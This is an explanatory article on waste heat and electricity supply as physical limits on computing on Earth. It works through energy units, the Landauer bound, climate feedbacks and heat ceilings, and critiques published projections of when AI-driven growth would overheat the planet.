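# Waste heat and energy supply as limits on Earth-based computing

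## Power, heat and computation: the quantities involved

Computers turn electricity into heat, so the supply of electricity and the removal of heat both limit how much computing a planet can support. The heat has to leave the building and eventually the planet, which loses energy only by radiating it into space. These limits long seemed remote because computers used so little of the world's energy. They still use only a small share, but their use is growing fast, mostly because of artificial intelligence (AI). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI models and most online services, used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% by 2030. How far that growth could go on Earth depends on a few physical quantities.

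### Energy, power and heat

Energy is measured in joules (J). Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit, the watt (W), is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is 10^9 W, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is 10^12 W. Electricity statistics usually use terawatt-hours (TWh) per year, which is also a unit of power. Dividing 1 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about 0.114 GW.

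Practically all the electricity that enters a computer becomes heat where it is used. A chip computes by moving electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, and the resistance of the silicon and wiring turns the energy of that charge into heat. Power supplies lose some energy as heat before the current reaches the chip. Fans move air, which friction then slows and warms. Light that leaves through a fibre-optic cable warms the receiver at the other end. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an AI data centre has to remove as much heat from one refrigerator-sized rack of servers as 30 natural gas boilers produce.

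Most other uses of energy also end as heat. The blog Do the Math, written by an astrophysicist at the University of California, San Diego, gives everyday examples. A moving car stirs the air, and the energy in the eddies turns into heat. Hammering a nail heats it. The exceptions, light sent directly into space and energy stored in raised things such as buildings, are very small.

"Waste heat" here means all the heat that used energy finally turns into. A computer turns practically all the electricity it draws into waste heat in this sense. Energy analysts use the term more narrowly. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, apply it to the roughly two-thirds of the world's primary energy that is lost before it can move a car or light a room. The remaining third also counts in the planet's heat balance, because it turns into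 heat a little later.

Primary power, the rate at which humanity uses energy from all sources, is about 20 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 J), or an average of 19 TW. That total covers only commercially traded fuels and omits the firewood people gather for themselves, so 20 TW is a reasonable round number. Older calculations use lower figures. Do the Math used 12 TW, so its multiples of "current use" are two-fifths smaller when restated against 20 TW.

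The Energy Institute's total also mixes two measures, counting coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel by the heat they release, but wind, solar and hydro power by the electricity they deliver. For nuclear power, the two measures differ by a factor of three, because reactors release about 31 exajoules of heat to generate about 10 exajoules of electricity. A data centre that runs on nuclear electricity therefore adds around three joules of heat for every joule its machines use, two at the power station and one at the servers.

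### Computation as power times efficiency

One identity connects energy to computing:

**computation per second = power × operations per joule**

The units are consistent with this, since multiplying joules per second by operations per joule gives operations per second. In AI the usual operation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the best efficiency at the time at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a chip that draws 1,000 W performs 10^16 FLOP per second, and a campus that draws a gigawatt performs 10^22.

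These figures are generous, because chips come near 10^13 FLOP per joule only with low-precision numbers and at full load, and part of a campus's electricity goes to cooling and power conversion instead of the chips. Forethought calls the note rough. An error of a factor of three or so matters little for questions about planetary limits, where the quantities span many powers of ten.

Total computation is energy multiplied by efficiency, just as the rate of computation is power multiplied by efficiency. Forethought estimates that a human performs the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would take 10^11 J, which a gigawatt campus draws in 100 seconds. The estimate for the brain is contested, but the example shows why power alone is a poor guide to how much thinking a planet could support.

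The available power and the energy used per operation together limit computation. If the power supply stops growing, computation can still grow as long as engineers keep increasing the number of operations per joule. If efficiency stops improving, doubling computation requires doubling power. If demand for computation grows faster than efficiency, power demand rises even though chips are becoming more efficient.

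Recent experience fits the third case. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, a pace it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and used it for more demanding tasks. Generating video or running long chains of reasoning and action can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. The tenfold figure also includes more than gains in operations per joule. Much of it comes from software that needs fewer operations for the same task, which does not change the heat produced by each operation.

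### The least energy an operation can cost

Physics sets a floor under the energy cost of one common step in computing. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, must release a minimum of heat:

**E = k_B T ln 2**

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the Landauer bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 J. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

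Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one. That lowers the entropy of the memory (roughly, the number of arrangements it might be in) by k_B ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing at least k_B T ln 2 of heat.

The bound applies to steps that destroy information, such as erasure. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle go below it. Converting the bound into a limit on energy per FLOP requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases, which depends on the circuit's design. Forethought assumes about ten, which would leave room for efficiency to rise by a factor of a few million.

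The same formula shows that computers can store very little of the energy they use as order in memory. This answers a reader of Do the Math who objected that a perfectly efficient civilisation might spend its energy on creating order, and so release no heat until the order decayed. Putting one bit of memory in order stores at most k_B T ln 2 of useful energy. Ordering 10^24 bits, about 125 billion terabytes, would store some 3,000 J, which a 1,000 W chip draws in three seconds. After that, the machine has to reuse its memory, which means erasing it.

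### How a planet sheds heat and takes in sunlight

Every warm surface radiates energy, mostly as invisible infrared light at everyday temperatures. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power:

**P = ε σ A T^4**

A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's power that the surface emits at the same temperature.

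One face of a perfectly black panel, one square metre in area, radiates 459 W at 300 K. A 1,000 W chip cooled only this way would need 2.2 square metres of panel, and more if the surroundings were warm, since they radiate back. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature, so heating the panel by 10%, to 330 K, raises its output by 46%, to 672 W.

A data centre on the ground does not need the panel, because it can pass its heat to air or water, but this only moves the heat elsewhere on Earth. Do the Math points out that Earth is surrounded by vacuum and so can lose heat only by radiation. When people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount, and the atmosphere determines how much warming that takes.

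Sunlight is Earth's main source of incoming energy. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it delivers about 1,361 W per square metre to a surface facing it directly. Earth presents a disc of 1.275 × 10^14 square metres, so it intercepts about 174,000 TW. Clouds, air, ice and land reflect some of this back to space. The reflected share, called the albedo, is above 0.8 for fresh snow, below 0.1 for open ocean under a high Sun, and about 0.3 for Earth as a whole. Earth absorbs the other 70%, about 120,000 TW, which warms the planet. Averaged over the globe's surface, which is four times the area of the disc, Earth intercepts about 340 W per square metre and absorbs about 240.

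### The power levels side by side

The table compares the main quantities. The third column gives each one averaged over Earth's whole surface, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, which is how climate scientists express heating.

| Quantity | Power (W) | W per m² of Earth's surface | Multiple of 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent AI chip | 1–2 × 10^3 | negligible | negligible |
| A gigawatt data-centre campus | 10^9 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |
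| All data centres, 2025, IEA (485 TWh) | 5.5 × 10^10 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| All data centres, 2025, Energy Institute (788 TWh) | 9.0 × 10^10 | 0.0002 | 0.0045 |
| World electricity generation, 2025 (32,202 TWh) | 3.7 × 10^12 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Primary power | 2 × 10^13 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 1.2 × 10^17 | 240 | 6,000 |
| Sunlight intercepted by Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 340 | 8,700 |
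| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | does not apply | 19 trillion |

Gigawatt data-centre campuses are recent. According to the IEA, a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (million watts), while large AI sites draw more than 100 megawatts. The largest site under construction could use as much electricity as two million households, or about 2 gigawatts by the agency's conversion.

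The two estimates of power use by all data centres differ by about 60%, and scope does not explain the gap. The higher estimate, which the Energy Institute takes from the market analysts S&P Global, covers 47 countries and leaves out server rooms and telecoms hubs, so it should be the lower of the two. It may be too high because it is based on installed capacity, and the IEA notes that operators often fill a new data centre with servers only gradually. By either estimate, data centres use less than half a percent of primary power, and the gap equals about three years of growth at the latest rate.

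The IEA reports that data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in a little over four years, and at the 50% growth rate of AI-focused sites, it would double in under two. The amount of sunlight reaching Earth is effectively constant on any timescale relevant here. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that the world's total energy demand grew by 1.3% in the same year, a rate at which it would double in more than fifty years. Electricity demand grew by nearly 3%, a rate at which it would double in about twenty-four years.

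The IEA already expects growth in data centres' electricity use to slow somewhat. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW, which implies growth of about 14% a year. Even that rate cannot continue indefinitely if the total electricity supply grows by only 3% a year. A fuel-based electricity supply cannot grow indefinitely either, because the Earth has to radiate away all the heat it produces. Greater efficiency can delay reaching either limit, but efficiency gains are also limited.

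## The view that Earth's ability to shed heat is the ceiling

Earth can radiate more heat only by getting hotter, so ever-growing use of non-solar energy must warm the planet. On this view, that warming is the final limit on industry on Earth, including computing. Switching to carbon-free fission or fusion does not remove the limit, because the heat they release warms the planet just as heat from burning coal does.

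Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, trace this argument to a 1969 paper by the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko. In 1975 the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that 2.1 × 10^15 W of added heat would warm Earth by 1 K (equal to 1 °C), the most he thought allowable. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial*, repeated his calculation for larger warmings. They stress that a given warming always corresponds to the same power, so slower growth only delays a civilisation in reaching it.

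The heat ceiling is the highest rate at which people can add heat to Earth without exceeding a given limit on warming. It depends on how strongly the climate responds to heat, which scientists can estimate, and on how much warming people choose to accept.

### From added heat to warming

When Earth is in balance, it absorbs 240 W of sunlight per square metre and radiates 240 W of infrared. If reactors released another 1 W per square metre, Earth would gain 241 W but at first still lose only 240 W, because radiation depends on temperature, which would not yet have changed. The surplus would warm the planet, making it radiate more, until it radiated 241 W and the warming stopped.

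The quantity that links heat to temperature is the climate feedback parameter, λ: the extra heat that Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre per kelvin. The new balance requires that λ times the warming equals the added heat per square metre. So

**ΔT = (P / A) / λ**

where ΔT is the warming, P is the added power in watts and A is Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres.

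This is the warming after the planet's temperature has settled, which takes a long time because most of the surplus heat goes into the ocean. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues), a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), finds that the ocean took up 91% of the heat that Earth gained in recent decades. It estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C, but that if carbon dioxide rose steadily by 1% a year, the planet would have warmed by only 1.8 °C when the doubling was reached. A civilisation whose heat output was growing quickly would likewise see only part of the warming that its current output would eventually cause. But waste heat stops when the machines are turned off, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for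 centuries.

### With and without climate feedbacks

The simplest estimate of λ treats Earth as a warm body whose atmosphere, clouds and ice do not change. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature increases it by about 4%. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, so one kelvin of warming is a 0.35% rise. This increases the outflow of 240 W per square metre by about 1.4%, or 3.3 W per square metre. Climate models, which calculate the radiation in detail, give nearly the same answer. Forster and colleagues put this response at 3.22 W/m²/K.

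The real planet changes as it warms, and most of the changes trap heat or increase the sunlight it absorbs. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas. The upper air also warms faster than the ground in much of the world and radiates more heat away, which cancels part of that effect. Together these take 1.30 W/m²/K off the bare response. Melting snow and sea ice expose darker ground and water, which takes off another 0.35, and changes in clouds take off 0.42. Other processes, such as changes in vegetation, nearly cancel out. This leaves 1.16 W/m²/K, so the same heat warms the real planet almost three times as much as the bare one.

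Adding 600 TW of heat, which is 30 times primary power, works out to 1.18 W per square metre of Earth's surface. That would warm the bare planet by 0.37 K (1.18 divided by 3.22) and the real one by 1.0 K (1.18 divided by 1.16). A warming of 1 K would take about 1,640 TW on the bare planet, or 82 times primary power, and about 590 TW on the real one.

The second figure is uncertain. The IPCC chapter gives λ a 90% range of 0.51 to 1.81, so 1 K could correspond to anything from 260 to 920 TW, or 13 to 46 times primary power. Other evidence suggests a value in the upper half of that range. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 W per square metre, and if that eventually warms Earth by 3 °C, λ is about 1.3 and 1 K corresponds to 670 TW. The warming so far gives a rougher estimate. By 2019, human activity had added a net 2.72 W per square metre and the planet had warmed by 1.29 °C. Earth was radiating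 away about 1.9 W of that addition and retaining the other 0.8 W. Dividing 1.9 by 1.29 gives a λ of about 1.5. Forster and colleagues expect λ to fall, however, as the pattern of warming over the oceans changes.

They also have high confidence that λ becomes smaller as the planet gets hotter, mainly because of water vapour and clouds, but they could not say by how much. Each further degree of warming would then take less heat than the last, so multiplying 590 TW by the number of degrees overstates the ceiling when the warming is large.

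### How much heat people add today

The atmospheric scientist Mark Flanner produced the first detailed map of waste heat for use in climate models, described in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). He took each country's energy use by source, distributed it within the country by population, and added rough daily and seasonal cycles. He left out wind and hydropower because they only redirect energy that is already moving through the air and water. (Solar panels add some heat, but less than the energy they deliver, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.) For 2005, the total was about 14 TW, or 0.028 W per square metre of Earth's surface.

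Balbi and Lingam use energy consumption in 2022 and get 0.04 W per square metre. Their figure is slightly too high because it includes wind and hydropower, but most of the difference from Flanner's is real growth in consumption. The heat from radioactive decay inside Earth is nearly twice as large, at 0.074 W per square metre.

Greenhouse gases currently heat the planet far more than waste heat does. The IPCC estimates that their forcing, the extra heating they cause, was 3.84 W per square metre in 2019. Waste heat adds about 1% of that amount. It equals about 1.5% of the net human forcing of 2.72 W per square metre, which is lower because air pollution particles reflect sunlight and offset part of the greenhouse effect. At the central value of λ, today's waste heat will eventually warm the planet by about 0.03 K.

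*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, by the economists Curtis and Lugauer (2025), gives a much higher estimate. It puts direct heating at about 0.1 W per square metre, and the contribution of greenhouse gases at only five to ten times as much. Direct heating of that size would require about 51 TW of energy use, two and a half times the actual amount. The ratio seems to compare waste heat with the imbalance that remains after a century of warming, which was 0.79 W per square metre in 2006–2018, rather than with the forcing that caused the warming. Direct heating is closer to a hundredth than a tenth of the greenhouse effect that people have added.

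Waste heat per square metre varies widely around the global average. The 2005 map shows 0.39 W per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the American centre where Flanner did the work, notes that these values are up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide. Flanner and colleagues list 2.1 for Japan and 4.2 for the Netherlands. The Dutch figure is more than greenhouse gases add on average worldwide.

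### Whether a watt at the ground warms as much as a watt of greenhouse forcing

The estimates of λ come mostly from studies of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by trapping infrared throughout the atmosphere, while waste heat enters at the bottom of the atmosphere. Flanner's group calls waste heat a "thermal" forcing rather than a radiative one.

The source of an extra watt makes little difference to the final balance, because the planet has to warm until it sends one more watt to space. Balbi and Lingam point out that a watt released at the ground warms the planet more than a watt of extra sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, because clouds, air and ice reflect part of the sunlight. That is a reason to compare waste heat with absorbed sunlight, as the formula above does, but it does not make waste heat more potent than greenhouse forcing, which scientists already measure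 as a net gain of energy.

Waste heat could still affect the climate differently from carbon dioxide because of where the heat goes. Heating the lowest air may change cloud cover in ways that carbon dioxide does not. Waste heat is also concentrated in the cities of the northern continents, and the strength of climate feedbacks depends on which parts of the planet warm most.

Flanner tested the effect in a climate model, releasing all the heat into the lowest layer of air. The heat levels of 2005 and those projected for 2040 (0.06 W per square metre) produced no clear continental-scale warming. A scenario for 2100 with 0.19 W per square metre, or about 97 TW, warmed continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The formula with feedbacks predicts a global average warming of only 0.16 K for that much heat, so the model's warming was concentrated near where people used the energy.

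Balbi and Lingam cite the same simulations in support of their simple model, which has no feedbacks. For the heat released over the United States and western Europe in that scenario, 1.2 W per square metre, their model gives 0.36 K of warming, against 0.44 to 0.54 K in the simulations. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because their formula describes a whole planet that can lose heat only to space, whereas winds carry much of a region's heat away. Including feedbacks would have given about 1 K, too much for a region that exports heat, and leaving them out happens to bring the result close to the simulations. The test therefore cannot show which value of λ suits the planet as a whole.

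No one seems to have settled the matter by running a modern climate model with hundreds of terawatts of added surface heat until the ocean fully adjusted. Until someone does, it is reasonable to count a watt of waste heat as a watt of greenhouse forcing. Any error this introduces is probably smaller than the uncertainty in λ, whose upper and lower values differ by a factor of more than three.

### How much warming to allow

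Authors differ even more in the warming limits they choose than in their climate models. Von Hoerner chose 1 K as a judgement about what people should tolerate, while Mullan and Haqq-Misra consider what people could survive. They draw on earlier heat-stress research, which suggests that air would become too hot and humid for sweating to cool the body at about 7 K of global warming in the tropics and about 12 K across most of the planet. Their model treats Earth as a radiating body with fixed albedo and emissivity. In this model, 7 K of warming takes 1.2 × 10^16 W, or 600 times primary power, and 12 K takes 2.2 × 10^16 W, or 1,100 times primary power.

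They acknowledge that the limits fall if albedo or emissivity changes, "as it probably would". The feedbacks change both, because melting ice lowers the albedo and water vapour lowers the effective emissivity. With λ at 1.16 W/m²/K, 4.1 × 10^15 W would warm Earth by 7 K and 7.1 × 10^15 W would warm it by 12 K, about a third of the published figures. Because λ shrinks with warming, the true values are probably lower still.

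The same paper uses 10^16 W as a rule of thumb for when direct heating becomes an important contributor to climate change, because that is roughly a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. This threshold is too high, since greenhouse gases are already changing the climate with a forcing of only 1.6% of absorbed sunlight. Waste heat would match that forcing at 2 × 10^15 W, a fifth of the paper's figure.

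Balbi and Lingam doubt that 12 K is a safe upper bound, because people depend on other species. They cite ecosystem simulations in which rapid warming of about 6 K set off a global collapse of biodiversity, as extinctions spread from one species to those that relied on it. With climate feedbacks included, 3.5 × 10^15 W of waste heat would cause 6 K of warming. That is 180 times the world's primary power use.

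The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas reached a lower figure when he asked how many microscopic robots the planet could run. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the most heat that human technology could release at about 10^15 W and calls this the "hypsithermal limit". Shared among ten billion people, it allows 100 kW each, about forty times today's average. The number is a judgement, not the result of a climate model. Freitas places it between the 10^14 W that he says flows through all the world's vegetation and the 2 × 10^15 W that climatologists had suggested might melt the polar ice caps. He also mentions a cautious alternative of 10^13 W. The world used roughly that much energy when he wrote and now uses more.

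The hypsithermal limit has held up well for a rough guess. It is 2.0 W per square metre, which would warm Earth by 1.7 K at the central value of λ, with a range of 1.1 to 3.8 K. The ice-cap figure is 3.9 W per square metre, almost exactly what doubling carbon dioxide would add.

Curtis and Lugauer use a curve common in climate economics rather than a single limit. In it, damage rises roughly with the square of the warming. With their numbers, 1 K of warming costs 0.4% of economic output, 7 K costs 18% and 12 K costs 39%. The global average temperature has not yet risen by 2 K, so the figures for large warmings are extrapolations. Still, they suggest that economic losses would be severe well before warming reached the limits of human survival.

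### The runaway greenhouse and the boiling point

Beyond some level of heating, the planet cannot reach a new balance while its oceans last. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which blocks infrared. Once the air is moist enough, almost all the infrared that reaches space comes from high layers whose temperature hardly changes as the ground heats up. The outflow then stops rising, meaning λ has fallen to zero. If the planet takes in more heat than this maximum outflow, it enters a runaway greenhouse, in which it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated.

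Standard calculations put the most heat Earth can radiate at roughly 280 to 300 W per square metre. Earth absorbs about 240 W per square metre of sunlight, which leaves room for 40 to 60 W per square metre of added heat, or 2 to 3 × 10^16 W in total. The margin could be larger, because dry regions such as deserts let more infrared escape than a uniformly moist atmosphere would, or smaller, because a warmer Earth with less ice would absorb more sunlight. Mullan and Haqq-Misra report that greenhouse gas emissions appear unlikely to set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Waste heat is not bounded by fossil fuel supplies in the same way, since fusion fuel could last far longer. In their simple model, 12 K of warming corresponds to 43 W per square metre of waste heat, which is already within the range where a runaway becomes possible.

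A planet can lose its water without a full runaway greenhouse. In a "moist greenhouse", water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Balbi and Lingam assume this begins at a surface temperature of about 330 K (± 10 K), 42 K warmer than today. In their model without feedbacks, it would take 8.7 × 10^16 W of waste heat to reach that temperature. Using the present value of λ lowers that to 2.5 × 10^16 W, and λ would shrink long before the planet warmed that much, which would lower the figure further.

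The paper also gives a far lower ceiling, which is unreliable. It concludes that a technological species on an Earth-like planet would lose habitable conditions at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. That corresponds to 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 W, or at most 2 W per square metre, about half of what greenhouse gases add to Earth now. The result appears to come from a units error. The formula requires sunlight in watts per square metre, but entering it as a multiple of Earth's present sunlight reproduces the published result.

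The boiling point of water is a poor measure of the ceiling on waste heat. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers how fast self-copying robots could consume all living things before their own heat stopped them, and uses the boiling point, 373 K, as one possible limit. Its formula assumes a nearly black planet without a greenhouse effect and implies that reaching this temperature would take 3.7 × 10^17 W of added heat. The model used by Mullan and Haqq-Misra gives 2.2 × 10^17 W. Both figures exceed all the sunlight that Earth intercepts. A runaway greenhouse effect would begin at about a tenth of that power, and the steam would raise the air pressure and with it the boiling point, so the oceans would evaporate without boiling.

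### The thresholds compared

The table gives these limits in the same units. The simple model has a fixed albedo and emissivity. The last three columns use λ = 1.16, except for the runaway greenhouse, where they use the maximum outflow. Freitas gives powers but not temperatures, so the warming in his two rows is calculated from λ.

| Limit | Warming | Simple model (W) | With feedbacks (W) | W per m² | Multiple of 20 TW |
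|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner's allowance | 1 K | 2.1 × 10^15 | 5.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Hypsithermal limit, Freitas | 1.7 K | none given | 1 × 10^15 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Melting ice caps, Freitas | 3.4 K | none given | 2 × 10^15 | 3.9 | 100 |
| Collapse of biodiversity, Balbi and Lingam | 6 K | 1.0 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 7.0 | 180 |
| Heat stress in the tropics, Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 7 K | 1.2 × 10^16 | 4.1 × 10^15 | 8.1 | 210 |
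| Heat stress across most of the planet, Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 12 K | 2.2 × 10^16 | 7.1 × 10^15 | 14 | 350 |
| Runaway greenhouse | no new balance | does not occur | 2–3 × 10^16 | 40–60 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Moist greenhouse, Balbi and Lingam | 42 K | 8.7 × 10^16 | below 2.5 × 10^16 | below 49 | below 1,200 |
| Boiling point of water | 85 K | 2.2 × 10^17 | runaway comes first | – | – |

All these figures treat waste heat as the only cause of warming, but greenhouse gases reduce the amount of waste heat that any temperature limit allows. The net human forcing of 2.72 W per square metre has the same effect as about 1,400 TW of waste heat, or 70 times primary power. Limiting warming to 2 K above pre-industrial temperatures allows a total forcing of 2.3 W per square metre at the central value of λ, which the current forcing already exceeds. A 3 K limit would leave room for about 390 TW of waste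 heat, or 19 times primary power. Cutting greenhouse gases would allow more waste heat, as might reflecting more sunlight to space.

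## The view that AI growth will reach the heat ceiling within decades

A heat ceiling is a fixed amount of power, so any energy use that keeps growing eventually reaches it. At the growth rates of the past half-century, that would take centuries. Several papers from 2026 argue that AI will reduce this to decades or even years, because data centres' electricity use is growing several times faster than the world's energy use.

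### How growth rates turn limits into dates

If energy use grows at a constant rate r, today's power P_now becomes P_now × e^(rt) after t years. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for t gives

**t = ln(P_limit / P_now) / r**

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is a fraction per year. Strictly, r is a continuous rate. For slow growth this hardly matters, since a rise of 2% from one year to the next corresponds to an r of 0.0198, but a yearly rise of 35% corresponds to only 0.30.

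With climate feedbacks, 1 K of warming takes about 590 TW of waste heat, or 30 times the world's current primary power use. If energy use grew at 2% a year, the average from 1975 to 2015, it would reach that level in about 170 years (ln 30 / 0.02). Energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025. The table repeats the calculation for other limits and growth rates, starting from 20 TW and assuming that all the growth comes from non-solar energy.

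| Limit | Power (TW) | Years at 1.3% | Years at 2% | Years at 7% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K of warming | 590 | 260 | 169 | 48 | 23 |
| 12 K of warming | 7,100 | 452 | 294 | 84 | 39 |
| Runaway greenhouse, lower estimate | 20,000 | 531 | 345 | 99 | 46 |
| Boiling point, model without feedbacks | 220,000 | 716 | 465 | 133 | 62 |

The date when growth reaches the heat ceiling depends far more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling adds one doubling time, which is 35 years at 2% growth and less than five years at 15%. Reaching the boiling point takes about 370 times as much power as 1 K of warming, but less than three times as long. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait. The disputed assumptions about climate feedbacks and tolerable warming therefore have relatively little effect on the date, although they greatly change the ceiling in watts.

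### Fifty years of predicted dates

Physicists made this calculation long before anyone applied it to AI. According to Arnold's *Robert Döpel and his model of global warming*, Döpel, a German physicist, built a climate model in 1973 that left out the greenhouse effect and treated waste heat as a "geophysical limit". Continued growth in energy production would reach that limit within the next few centuries.

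*Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner, 1975) gave a much earlier date. It mainly argued that settling other planets could not solve the problem of population growth, but it also estimated when waste heat would warm the Earth by 1 K. In von Hoerner's model, that much warming corresponds to a power of 2.1 × 10^15 W. If world energy use grew at 7% a year, as it then did in Western economies, it would reach that level in about 2050.

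The world would have had to use about 365 TW in 2025 to be on course for that date at 7% growth, but it used 19 TW. At 2% growth from today's level, energy use would reach the same limit in about 230 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra attribute the delay to the lower growth rate and point out that von Hoerner relied on Western data from a period of unusually strong growth.

By their own calculation, warming would reach 12 K in 2370 at 2% annual growth, in 2290 at 2.6% (the average since 1850), and in about 2120 if growth returned to 7%. Their climate model leaves out feedbacks. Including them cuts the heat output needed for 12 K of warming to a third of their figure, but at 2% growth this only moves the date from 2370 to about 2320.

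The best-known version is by Tom Murphy, the astrophysicist who writes Do the Math. His *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) starts from the energy use of the United States, which has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy used 2.3% for his projections, which is convenient because it means a tenfold increase every century. In Murphy's dialogue *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, republished by Resilience, the physicist tells the economist that this rate would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point in about 400 years, whatever the technology. A UC San Diego summary of his later work starts from 18 TW and puts the boiling point just beyond 400 years (the formula gives 409).

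Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet would lose habitable conditions in less than about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. The starting level of energy use makes little difference, because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the heat limit and that level. At the same growth rate, a civilisation that began with a tenth of our energy use would have 230 more years.

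*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* ties the argument to economic growth. It sets a limit of 7 °C of warming and assigns 2 to 5 °C of that to greenhouse gases, which leaves 2 to 5 °C for waste heat. If energy use keeps its historical relation to economic output, growth of 2% a year would reach the limit within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power. The formula gives a similar result. With feedbacks, 2 to 5 °C corresponds to about 1,200 to 3,000 TW, which energy use growing at 2% a year would reach in 200 to 250 years.

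### Boiling in 67 years

AI accounts for a small part of the world's energy use, but that part is growing much faster than the rest and will eventually dominate the total if both growth rates hold. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) report in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its power demand has grown by 15% a year over the past five years. The underlying data cover all data centres, not only those that run AI. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, after which its growth rate would largely determine how fast the total grows. They calculate that at 15% annual growth, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point in 67 years.

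More efficient chips do not fully answer this argument, because the 15% growth rate is for electricity use and already reflects recent efficiency gains. Electricity use could grow even faster if those gains slow as chips approach the Landauer bound.

The calculation wrongly applies the growth rate of data centres to the whole world's primary energy use, which is 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. For that total to grow by 15% a year, heating, transport and steelmaking would have to grow as fast as data centres. Data centres draw about 55 GW. At 15% a year, they would take 39 years to reach 20 TW, so every date the paper derives from the 15% rate should be 39 years later.

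The paper also seems to mix two temperatures. Its formula compares the power Earth radiates now with the power it would radiate at 373 K, but the paper does not state the present temperature it uses. The published coefficient of 10.0 follows if that temperature is 255 K, the temperature at which a perfect radiator would give off as much heat as Earth does. The surface is warmer, at 288 K, because the atmosphere traps heat. Comparing 255 K with a boiling surface ignores that trapping for the boiling Earth but not for the present one. With 288 K, the coefficient falls to 9.3 and the wait from 67 years to 62, so this mistake made the result less alarming. Correcting the starting point as well gives 101 years.

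*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) calls the 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 373 K. This is correct, but the post mistakes the 633 exajoules, which is the world total, for the demand of data centres alone. It therefore suggests adding the energy needed to build the machines, which that total already includes.

If their power use grew by 15% a year from 55 GW, data centres alone would produce enough heat for 1 K of warming in 62 years, and could set off a runaway greenhouse in 85. If nuclear reactors supplied the electricity, the heat would triple and both dates would come seven years sooner. Despite its errors, the argument therefore still supports a weaker claim, that heat from computing would become a serious climate problem if 15% growth continued until the late 2080s.

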